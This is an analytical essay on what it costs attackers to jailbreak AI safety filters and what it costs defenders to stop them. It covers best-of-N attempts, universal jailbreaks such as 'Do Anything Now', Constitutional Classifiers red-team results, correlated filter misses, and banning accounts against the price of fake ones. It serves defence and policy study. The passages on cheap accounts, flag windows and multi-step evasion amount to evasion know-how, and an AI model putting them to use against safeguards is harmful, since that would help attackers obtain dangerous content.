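| Claude 3 Opus | $1,311 | 147 | $9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $1,352 | 124 | $11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $2,167 | 101 | $21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $3,428 | 79 | $43 |

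The last column includes the money spent on requests that never produced a hit. Grading accounted for about 95% of the cost on the cheapest models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Flash still cost almost seven times as much to attack as GPT-4o mini, apparently because each request took more attempts and the grader read more failures.

These models date from 2024. For newer ones, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At one cent an attempt, a hit would cost 71 cents on Astra and 18 cents on Neon.

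Both prices are probably far below what an attacker would pay for one particular answer. The tracker uses jailbreaks that took work to design, and some run over several messages. Using an average hit rate can also make the price look too low. For the earlier pair of requests, with p = 10% and 0.01%, the average p gives 20 attempts per hit, but the two requests need 10 and 10,000 attempts, an average of 5,005.

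### Why one hit may be worth little

A successful text works again only about 30% of the time at temperature 1. Hughes and colleagues give this average as roughly 20% in their introduction, 30% in the main text and 32% in a table caption. The six values in the table average 29%, so 30% is a fair summary. The rate was about 45% for the two Claude models and 15% for the two Gemini models.

This unreliability hardly matters to an attacker who wants another answer to the same request. At a 30% success rate, each further answer takes about three attempts, and it may fill gaps in the first answer or expose a mistake. But a text containing one request gets answers only to that request, so for the next question the attacker's chance of success per attempt returns to p. Hughes and colleagues also describe many failed experiments in their search for a universal jailbreak for audio models.

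Hits can also be incomplete. Hughes and colleagues describe most of their successes as comprehensive, but they counted an answer as a success if it contained any relevant information. When they attacked Cygnet, the commercial system with several defences, 90% of the answers that their grader marked as harmful contained a notice that the system had interrupted the model, so the attacker got only the part before the notice. If a share u of hits is usable, a usable hit costs the price of a hit divided by u. For example, if a hit costs $10 and one in four is usable, a usable hit costs $40.

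### A task with three steps

Suppose a harmful task has three steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p = 1%. If the attacker can retry each step separately, each step takes 100 attempts on average. The whole task then takes an average of 300 attempts, which cost $3 at one cent each.

If all three steps must succeed in one uninterrupted run, the chance of success is 0.01³, or one in a million. The attacker needs a million runs on average. Nearly all of them end at the first step, so the total is about 1.01 million attempts, which cost about $10,100.

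The smaller number of attempts is enough only if the attacker can keep the results of successful steps and retry just the blocked one. Someone asking separate questions about a process can usually do that. An AI agent on a long job might not be able to if a block at any step ends the session and loses the work.

An attacker who can't check individual answers may also have to restart the whole task. Suppose the task has three steps and the attacker has a hit for each, but each answer is correct only half the time and a mistake shows up only when the finished process fails. All three answers are correct one time in eight, so the attacker would need to carry out the process eight times on average, with fresh answers each time. The attempts on the classifier would cost about $24. The materials for eight trials could cost far more, and the trials could take much longer and might attract attention.

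Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a task has three steps with success rates of 10%, 1% and 0.01% per attempt, and the attacker can retry each step separately. The task then takes 10,110 attempts on average, and the hardest step accounts for 99% of them. A defender can therefore make the whole task take many attempts by protecting one step well, provided the attacker can't skip that step or find the answer elsewhere.

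### The price of a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak removes most of this advantage. If one method gets an answer 75% of the time on every step, a three-step run succeeds 42% of the time, so the attacker needs two or three runs on average instead of a million. An early universal jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", a text from the first months of ChatGPT. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that users could add it to almost any restricted question and get an answer.

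An attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then use it many times. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tried to measure the cost of finding one for four leading models. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, all built from publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biological or cyber threats.

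According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI concludes that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

If the failed search cost $14,200, that conclusion is somewhat too strong. Assuming attacks are independent, an attacker whose expected cost for one success was $14,200 would have a 37% chance of finding nothing after spending that much. If the expected cost were about $4,700, the chance of finding nothing for the same $14,200 would be 5%. The 95% lower limit on the expected cost is therefore about $4,700, which is still 17 times the price for Gemini.

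Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. Random assembly found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini. The expert-guided attacks, though half as many, found 385 and 231. An attacker without that expertise would presumably have to pay for more attempts.

A universal jailbreak is worth its price only if the attacker needs enough answers. If each best-of-N hit costs $10, the $58 jailbreak pays for itself after six answers, the $278 one after 28, and the $14,200 one after 1,420. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can go to another. Someone who would accept an answer from any of the four models needs to pay only $58, unless the cheapest model to break lacks the knowledge they need.

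### Rating a jailbreak's severity

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards.

The draft has four scores, each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Two cover severity: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and how many kinds of task it works on. The other two cover likelihood:

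- **Ease of discovery** is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes heavy spending on model use, special access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up.
- **Ease of deployment** is 0 if a knowledgeable person has to steer the attack, and 3 if a novice can run it automatically with little effort.

One score roughly measures the cost of finding a jailbreak, and the other the cost of using it. The Forum invited comments on the draft until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

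Best-of-N's rating on this scale could depend on whether an assessor scores the method or one of the texts it produced. The method is public and easy to automate, which suggests high scores for discovery and deployment. A single successful text takes a search to find and works on only one request, which suggests low scores for discovery and scope.

Anthropic published a similar draft in July 2026, also for cybersecurity, that deals more directly with the work of sorting hits from failures. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if it produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. Anthropic also gives the three-step argument in words, saying that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

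### Vassilev's proof and the cost of finding an attack

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that for any finite set of guardrails (filters, rules and other safeguards), some harmful prompt will defeat it. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, which publicised the proof in June 2026 after it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

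The argument concerns a checker, a program that reads a statement with a proposed proof and accepts it only if the proof is valid. It runs as follows:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "no program of length n or less outputs this prompt". Only finitely many programs are that short, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
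3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. That program needs some fixed code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is much shorter than n.
5. A program shorter than n would then output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't confirm any of these true statements.

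This doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without settling that question. By Vassilev's definition, the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. A filter that blocks everything is a counterexample, since the theorem applies to it too. A sound version of the claim would have to require the filter to let ordinary requests through. Vassilev's second theorem, for real systems with a maximum prompt length, has the same gap.

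The conclusion may still be true. Vassilev also argues less formally that language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to anticipate every disguise, and the experiments with filters are consistent with that.

Even if some prompt always gets through, the theorem doesn't establish how much it costs to find one. There are about 10^198 possible texts of 100 ordinary keyboard characters. If exactly one of them defeats a filter, an attacker drawing texts at random at one cent each would spend about 10^196 dollars on average to find it. If one in a thousand does, the average cost is $10.

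Vassilev accepts that the proof gives attackers no method for finding exploits, and sees this as the defender's opportunity. He recommends that defenders constantly search for new attacks, continuously update the guardrails, and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the goal is for the cost of finding new exploits to exceed attackers' resources.

Taken literally, that goal is too weak. If the expected cost of a success equals an attacker's budget, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding. If the expected cost is ten times the budget, the chance is 9.5%, but ten such attackers working independently again have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The defender therefore has to compare the expected cost with the combined budget of everyone who wants the answer.

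Updates also help only if they generalise beyond the texts testers have found. When one variant in a thousand works, blocking only those texts leaves p almost unchanged, because an attacker will probably find different ones.

At one cent an attempt, an attacker with $10,000 can make a million attempts at a request. To keep that attacker's chance of success below 10%, the defender needs p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to be less than about one in 9.5 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 28 million attempts with no successes, which at the same price would cost the defender $284,000 for a single request.

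## What does the defender pay for a lower miss rate?

Most of the money and time a filter takes is spent on exchanges with harmless users. The developer pays to run the filter on every exchange, however few attackers there are. Harmless users lose time when the filter blocks them, and some may leave for another service. The developer also pays for people or programs to review flags, most of which will be mistakes if attacks are rare.

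Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, nearly all of them harmless. Its developer lowers the classifier's threshold, which cuts an attacker's chance of success on each attempt at some request from 1% to 0.1% but raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%.

| | Old threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's expected attempts per hit | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attacker's cost per hit, at one cent an attempt | $1 | $10 |
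| Harmless exchanges blocked per day | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Reviewers needed, at one minute per flag | about 210 | about 1,040 |

The attacker pays $9 more for a hit, while the service blocks 400,000 more harmless exchanges every day and needs about 830 more reviewers to read every flag. (The reviewers work eight-hour days. In practice a developer would probably check only a sample, or use a program.)

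The formula for repeated attempts also applies to honest users. If blocks are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day has a 2% chance of being blocked at least once that day at the old threshold and a 9.5% chance at the new one.

Moving the threshold can lower p only so far. To stop the attacker in the last section who had $10,000, p had to be below about one in 9.5 million, which is almost four more tenfold cuts from 0.1%. If each of those cuts also multiplied false positives by five, the filter would block 62.5% of harmless exchanges after the third, and the fourth would be impossible because the rate would have to exceed 100%. Real filters don't have to follow that pattern, but a developer who wants p that low will need to improve the filter as well as move the threshold.

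### When a stricter threshold is worth it

Leaving aside the cost of reviewing flags, the stricter threshold is worth having if

attackers per day × fall in each one's chance of success × harm from a success > extra harmless blocks per day × cost of one block

How much a lower miss rate reduces an attacker's chance of success depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. The table shows the invented service with one attacker a day.

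| Attempts available | Chance of a hit, p = 1% | Chance of a hit, p = 0.1% | Extra harmless blocks per success prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 4.7 million |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 740,000 |
| 250 | 92% | 22% | 570,000 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.1 million |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 8.9 billion |

The stricter threshold helps most against an attacker with about 250 attempts, because someone with ten attempts would probably fail under either threshold and someone with 10,000 will succeed under either. A developer who can cut attacks short, for instance by banning accounts, therefore gets more protection from the same threshold.

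Suppose a harmless block costs the user and the developer a combined ten cents. Preventing one success by the attacker with 250 attempts then costs about $57,000. That is well worth paying if the request would have helped someone build a chemical weapon, but far too much if it would have produced a phishing email. With 100 such attackers a day, the cost falls to about $570 per success prevented, because the number of harmless blocks stays the same.

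Reducing the cost of a block has the same effect as reducing the number of blocks. If a less capable model answers blocked requests, as on Anthropic's Fable 5, many users will still get what they needed. If that cut the cost of a block from ten cents to one cent, the developer could accept ten times as many blocks for the same benefit.

### What the first Constitutional Classifiers cost

The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*, released in January 2025, show how much false positives can vary between versions of one design. Sharma and colleagues prioritised robustness in their prototype, and 183 active participants in the red-teaming programme described earlier spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai. At that rate, it would block about 44 million exchanges a day on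 the invented service.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that a company could plausibly deploy. They limited its scope to chemical weapons, used a smaller language model as the filter and reset the thresholds. They also expanded its constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted topics from which a language model generates training examples.

According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, 86% of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts succeeded when the model had only its own safety training, compared with 4.4% when the filters were added. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

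Most of that computation went to processing prompts. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so the input filter processed about 97% of the text.

The extra refusals fell mainly on people who asked about chemistry. On ordinary chemistry conversations from WildChat, the filters blocked 3.4% beyond what the model itself refused, about nine times the average increase across all traffic. At that rate, and if blocks were independent, a student who sent 20 chemistry questions would have a roughly even chance of being blocked at least once. The filters blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one exam-style test set and 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level set.

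Covering more topics also increases false positives. A version of the improved filters that covered the prototype's wider range of topics, including biological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

Better training can reduce misses without adding false positives. When Sharma and colleagues added examples of permitted topics to the training data, the filters' robustness improved by more than 40%. A filter that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold within the same limit on false positives. Larger filters generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, so a developer can improve accuracy by using more computing power instead of blocking more harmless questions.

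The output filter can also stop an answer too late. In a check of 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the filter stopped the answer only after the user could have read something harmful. Blocking sooner would mean acting on weaker evidence, which would presumably stop more harmless answers too.

### The public test

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 chats.

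Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline because that participant had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the method for several questions. Anthropic paid the four $55,000, on top of the $95,000 it had paid in the earlier programme.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker without expertise would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses it found.

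The programmer Simon Willison objected that Anthropic had set the wrong goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Whether he is right depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker must complete every step of a process. The attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that the filters let through full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest.

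Each step then succeeds 77% of the time, compared with 95% without filters. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about two in a million. For a one-step process, it falls only from 95% to 77%, so Willison's objection is strongest when a single answer can do serious harm. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration and accept that real attackers could recover from some mistakes by asking again.

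### Why 4.4% isn't the chance of a hit

The 4.4% comes from thousands of different attack prompts spread over ten questions, so it is not an estimate of p, the hit rate for variants of one request. If p were 4.4%, an attacker would need about 23 attempts per hit on average and would have a 99% chance of success within 103.

As with filters A and B, trying each prompt once can't show whether the same 440 of the 10,000 prompts would succeed every time or whether each prompt would succeed 4.4% of the time. The formula applies only in the second case.

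The public test suggests that p was far below 4.4% for at least some of the questions. If every chat had a 4.4% chance of answering the current question, eight questions would take about 180 chats. The participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, yet only four of the 339 finished. This is only a rough check, not a measurement of p, because many participants presumably gave up early and the prompts they wrote weren't the synthetic ones. All 339 got past the first question, so it was evidently much easier than the later ones.

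### Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, released in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to reduce misses, false positives and compute use together. They compared four systems. The first, from the previous generation, had separate input and output filters. The second, an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with its question. The third, a two-stage cascade, adds a first-stage classifier that uses less compute and selects the exchanges that need a closer look. The fourth, the production system, replaces that first-stage classifier with a probe.

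| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

(A high-risk vulnerability, as before, answers more than five of the eight target questions.)

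Using an exchange classifier, which reads the exchange as a whole, roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities. They found four attacks that got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. But the exchange classifier used a larger model to read the answers, so it cost 50% more to run.

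The cascade more than made up for that extra computing. A screen checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a filter that uses more computing and makes the final decision. Because the screen doesn't block anything itself, it can flag far more harmless traffic than a filter that does. The screen used about a third as much computing as the second filter and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the cascade needed 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the computing required to run the second filter on everything.

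The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier. A newer model and more efficient software accounted for a factor of about three, and the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Cunningham and colleagues also note that OpenAI has used two stages in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's cheaper stage screens for dangerous subject matter, such as biology, while Anthropic's screens for attempted attacks.

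The screen accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation, so further savings had to come from a screen that needed less. A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

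In the production system, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the more compute-intensive filter, and the system combined their scores with nearly equal weights. It refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on. Cunningham and colleagues measured this over a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, with the filter running in the background. On the invented service, 0.05% would be 50,000 refusals a day.

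Anthropic puts the computing cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The earlier figure of 23.7% was relative to a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the relative costs in the table are a better guide to the saving. In the table, the production system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, by comparing it with the earlier 0.38%. This overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% was a statistically insignificant rise in a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for the last generation on live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The production system also refused more traffic than the two systems before it. Compared with the cascade, Anthropic accepted about 40% more refusals in exchange for an eightfold cut in computing.

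### How strong is the red-team evidence?

The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, with one found in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. But one discovery is too few to tell whether it is more robust than the cascade. If discoveries occurred independently at the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would yield one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the last generation's rate, that result would occur about 12% of the time.

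The evidence that exchange classifiers beat separate filters is somewhat better. The three newer systems together had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. Other things changed too, including the guarded models, half of the target questions and the way the bounties rewarded partial success.

These rates count discoveries of a method per query, not the share of queries that get through. Once someone has found a method, they can reuse it with a much higher rate of success. The production system's one discovery in 198,000 queries is therefore weak evidence of how often random variants of one request would get through.

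No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade or the production system. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. When nobody in a bounty programme finds a jailbreak, that is evidence about the people who took part, and better-equipped attackers may still find one.

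Cunningham and colleagues also found that software faults can act as jailbreaks. In the earlier programme, an apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had fired. A developer therefore has to pay for testing the whole system, because a lower miss rate doesn't help if the output is blocked too late.

### When two filters' misses multiply

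Adding a filter can lower either misses or false positives, depending on how the developer combines the verdicts. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful exchanges and block 1% of harmless ones. Their errors could be independent or fall on exactly the same exchanges.

| Rule | Misses: independent / identical | False positives: independent / identical |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags | 1% / 10% | 1.99% / 1% |
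| Block only if both flag | 19% / 10% | 0.01% / 1% |

The combined miss rate of two filters is the product of their individual miss rates only when either filter can block an attack on its own and their misses are independent. If both filters miss the same attacks, adding the second does not lower the miss rate.

A simple cascade instead blocks an exchange only if both the screen and a second, more compute-intensive filter flag it. The two stages' false positive rates can multiply, giving a lower combined rate, but an attack gets through if either stage misses it. The screen therefore has to be very sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues set their screen to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming and relied on the second filter to clear the harmless exchanges that the screen flagged.

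When either filter can block, the general formula for the share that both miss is

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses (0 if they are independent). For two filters that each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 5.5%, compared with 1% if the misses are independent.

When filters are good, even a weak correlation between them can raise their combined miss rate several times over. Two filters that each miss 1% of attempts would together miss 0.01% if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, they would miss 0.11%, about eleven times as much. A developer who multiplied the two rates would expect an attacker to need an average of 10,000 attempts to get past both filters, but the actual average would be about 920.

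Cunningham and colleagues looked for filters that make different mistakes. They ranked about 7,000 red-team exchanges by the score each filter gave them and compared the rankings. The rankings from two separate classifiers agreed more with each other than the probe's ranking did with a separate classifier's. A plausible reason is that the separate classifiers were both language models reading the text, while the probe worked from the guarded model's activations.

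The combinations performed as expected from those correlations. Averaging the scores of the probe and a separate classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers helped only modestly, even though it took far more compute than adding a probe.

This supports choosing filters that work in different ways, but it doesn't justify multiplying their miss rates. The rankings still agreed to some extent, and a correlation between scores isn't the ρ in the formula, which concerns only the attacks that score below each filter's threshold. Averaging the scores also differs from letting either filter block, because a very low score from one filter can offset a high score from the other.

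Two filters' misses can also be correlated because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose each filter misses 20% of the variants of the harder half of requests and none of the rest, and the filters' misses are independent within each request. Each filter then misses 10% of all variants on average, but both miss the same variant 2% of the time, twice the product of their averages. On the harder half, both miss 4% of variants, so an attacker with one of those requests would need 25 attempts on average to get past both filters.

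### The safety margin on Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many false positives when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It also moved staff from other teams, doubling the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before release.

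The margin is meant to make a filter's mistakes less harmful. An attack that barely gets past a filter with a wide margin will often reach only material that was probably harmless. An attempt counts as a hit only if it gets a harmful answer, so the margin can lower p even when the filter fails. The drawback is that the filter also blocks harmless users' requests that fall inside the margin.

The US government placed export controls on the model three days after launch, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It restored the model on 1 July with a new filter, although it maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and no dangerous capability unique to the model.

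Anthropic reports that the new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker using it would need more than 100 attempts on average to get past the filter. Anthropic adds that the outputs that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make useful outputs even rarer.

The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so readers can't calculate how many more harmless requests it blocks for each successful attack it prevents. When the filter blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

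Anthropic had already changed course on another set of Fable 5 safeguards, which restricted work on developing advanced language models. It told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible to users, and apologised for making the wrong trade-off. It also warned that false positives might rise as it refined the filters. Hiding a safeguard probably makes each false positive worse for the user, because someone who doesn't know about the block can't respond by rephrasing the question or switching to another model.

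Anthropic accepted the false positives from the near-total block on biology at launch because it considered the possible harm catastrophic. It said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Users in other fields therefore got the model sooner, but biologists had to use a less capable one.

The retrained filter, released in August, still blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic accepts that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and plans to give researchers access through separate programmes for trusted users. Checking who users are would let a developer keep a strict threshold for the public while blocking fewer legitimate scientists. It would also give attackers a reason to steal verified accounts, which would face a looser filter.

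## Can repeated rejections be used to stop the attacker?

At a hit rate of 0.1%, an attacker fails about 999 times for every success. If the filter blocks each failure, the developer collects about 999 flags from an attacker pursuing a single request. An ordinary user of a filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate gets about one flag in 1,000 exchanges. A developer who counts flags can therefore distinguish the attacker from an ordinary user long before the attacker is likely to succeed, provided the developer can trace the flags to one account.

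Suppose the developer bans an account at its fifth flag. If every failed attempt leaves a flag, each account gets five attempts, and the chance that at least one of them is a hit is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5 ≈ 0.5%

The attacker therefore needs about 200 accounts on average. For someone with only one account, the chance of a hit falls from 63% (within 1,000 attempts) to 0.5%.

More generally, if the ban comes at the bth flag and p is small, the attacker needs about 1/(b × p) accounts. A ban at the first flag would raise the number to 1,000, and a ban at the fiftieth would lower it to about 20. The attacker also needs fewer accounts if some failed attempts aren't flagged, for instance because the filter misses a variant but the model refuses it. If half the failures go unflagged, each account lasts for about ten attempts and 100 accounts are enough.

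### The price of 200 accounts

Whether 200 accounts is a serious obstacle depends on what an account costs. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index in December 2025. The index tracks what vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message on more than 500 online platforms. The table gives its average prices for the year to July 2025. The 1,000 attempts themselves would cost $10 at one cent each.

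| Country | One verification | 200 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $16 |
| UK | $0.10 | $20 |
| US | $0.26 | $52 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $648 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $986 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Those prices protect a service only if it rejects numbers from cheaper countries.

If an account costs A and an attempt costs c, the ban adds A/b to the price of every attempt:

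expected cost of a hit ≈ (c + A/b) / p

At the US price, the ban raises the cost of a hit from $10 to about $62. The attacker with $10,000 from the earlier example could make about 161,000 attempts at a request instead of a million. To keep that attacker's chance of success below 10%, the developer would need p below one in 1.5 million, compared with one in 9.5 million without the ban. That is a real improvement, but the filter still has to provide most of the protection.

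More expensive accounts and a better filter multiply each other's effect. To bring the attacker's expected cost per success to $10,000, an account would have to cost about $50 at p = 0.1%, but only $5 at p = 0.01%.

These prices are only a rough guide to AI services, because the university's announcement doesn't include any for them and a text message may be only one of several checks. Some verifications also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If an attacker had to pay for failures at the lower success rate, 200 accounts would cost about $250 instead of $52.

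However, OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that the company generally doesn't require a phone number to use ChatGPT. Developers do need one to get their first API key (the code that lets a program use the models), and OpenAI rejects internet phone numbers because they are associated with fraud.

### Harmless users who reach five flags

A user who makes 1,000 harmless exchanges at a 0.1% false-positive rate gets one flag on average. If the filter's errors are independent, about 0.36% of such users will get at least five flags. On a service with ten million such users, a developer that bans accounts at five flags would ban about 36,000 harmless people. If 100 attackers each lost 200 accounts to bans over the same period, nearly two-thirds of all bans would still fall on harmless users.

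A stricter threshold makes this much worse. In the last section's invented service, it raised false positives from 0.1% to 0.5%, so about 56% of harmless users would reach five flags within 1,000 exchanges. Moving the ban to the thirteenth flag would cut that to about 0.2%, but each attacker's account would then last for 13 attempts. The stricter threshold also cut p from 1% to 0.1%. If the ban had stayed at five flags, this would have raised the number of accounts an attacker needs from about 20 to 200. With the later ban, the number rises only to about 77.

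A user's false positives are unlikely to be independent, because they depend on the topic and most people keep writing about the same topics. The first Constitutional Classifiers, for example, increased the refusal rate about nine times as much on ordinary chemistry conversations as on traffic in general. Suppose 1% of users are biology researchers with a false-positive rate of 5%, and everyone else has a rate of 0.05%. The average is still about 0.1%, but after 1,000 exchanges practically every researcher has reached five flags, compared with about 0.02% of other users. The developer bans nearly three times as many harmless people as it would if errors were independent, and 98% of them are biology researchers.

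Retries add to the clustering. A researcher whose harmless question gets blocked will probably reword it and send it again, which can produce a second and third flag. A program that only counts flags can't distinguish this from the start of a best-of-N attack.

Developers don't seem to have published figures on how false flags are distributed across users. The nearest evidence is that they make exceptions for certain professions. According to OpenAI's safety guide for developers, the company may currently block users over suspicious biology or chemistry activity, and it offers a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences.

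### Counting rules, reviewers and identity checks

Under a lifetime count of flags, almost everyone eventually reaches the limit. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a user who sends 20 harmless messages a day will send 10,000 in about 16 months, with a 97% chance of getting at least five flags in that time.

Counting only flags from the past seven days solves that problem for most people. The same user has about a one in 2.5 million chance of five false flags in any given week. But a biology researcher with a 5% false-positive rate averages seven false flags a week and has an 83% chance of reaching five. The window also lets a patient attacker fail four times a week on each account without being banned. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with one account would need almost five years on average to succeed, but one with 200 accounts would need about nine days.

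A developer could instead look at the share of an account's exchanges that the filter flags. That share is close to 100% for an account used only for a best-of-N attack, and 5% for the researcher. An attacker could lower the share by also sending harmless messages, but getting it down to 5% takes 19 of them per attempt, which raises the $10 bill to $200.

Human review takes less time if reviewers start with accounts instead of single flags. On the service with ten million users, a filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate produces ten million flags over 1,000 exchanges per user. Reading them all at one minute per flag takes about 167,000 hours. Reviewing the 36,000 accounts that reach five flags, at ten minutes each, takes 6,000 hours. The reviewer also sees each account's flags together, which makes it easier to tell five garbled versions of one question from five separate questions about viruses.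 If errors cluster as in the example above, about 102,000 accounts reach five flags, and reviewing them takes 17,000 hours.

Identity checks raise the price of an account. They can also solve the problem of researchers whose legitimate work triggers flags, since a developer who knows that someone works in a virology laboratory can allow that person more flags. But the checks burden people who have no suitable documents or don't want an AI company to hold them, and they make legitimate users wait for approval. A developer can limit that burden by asking for identification only after several flags, although many of the people asked would then be harmless researchers.

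### What developers' documents say about bans

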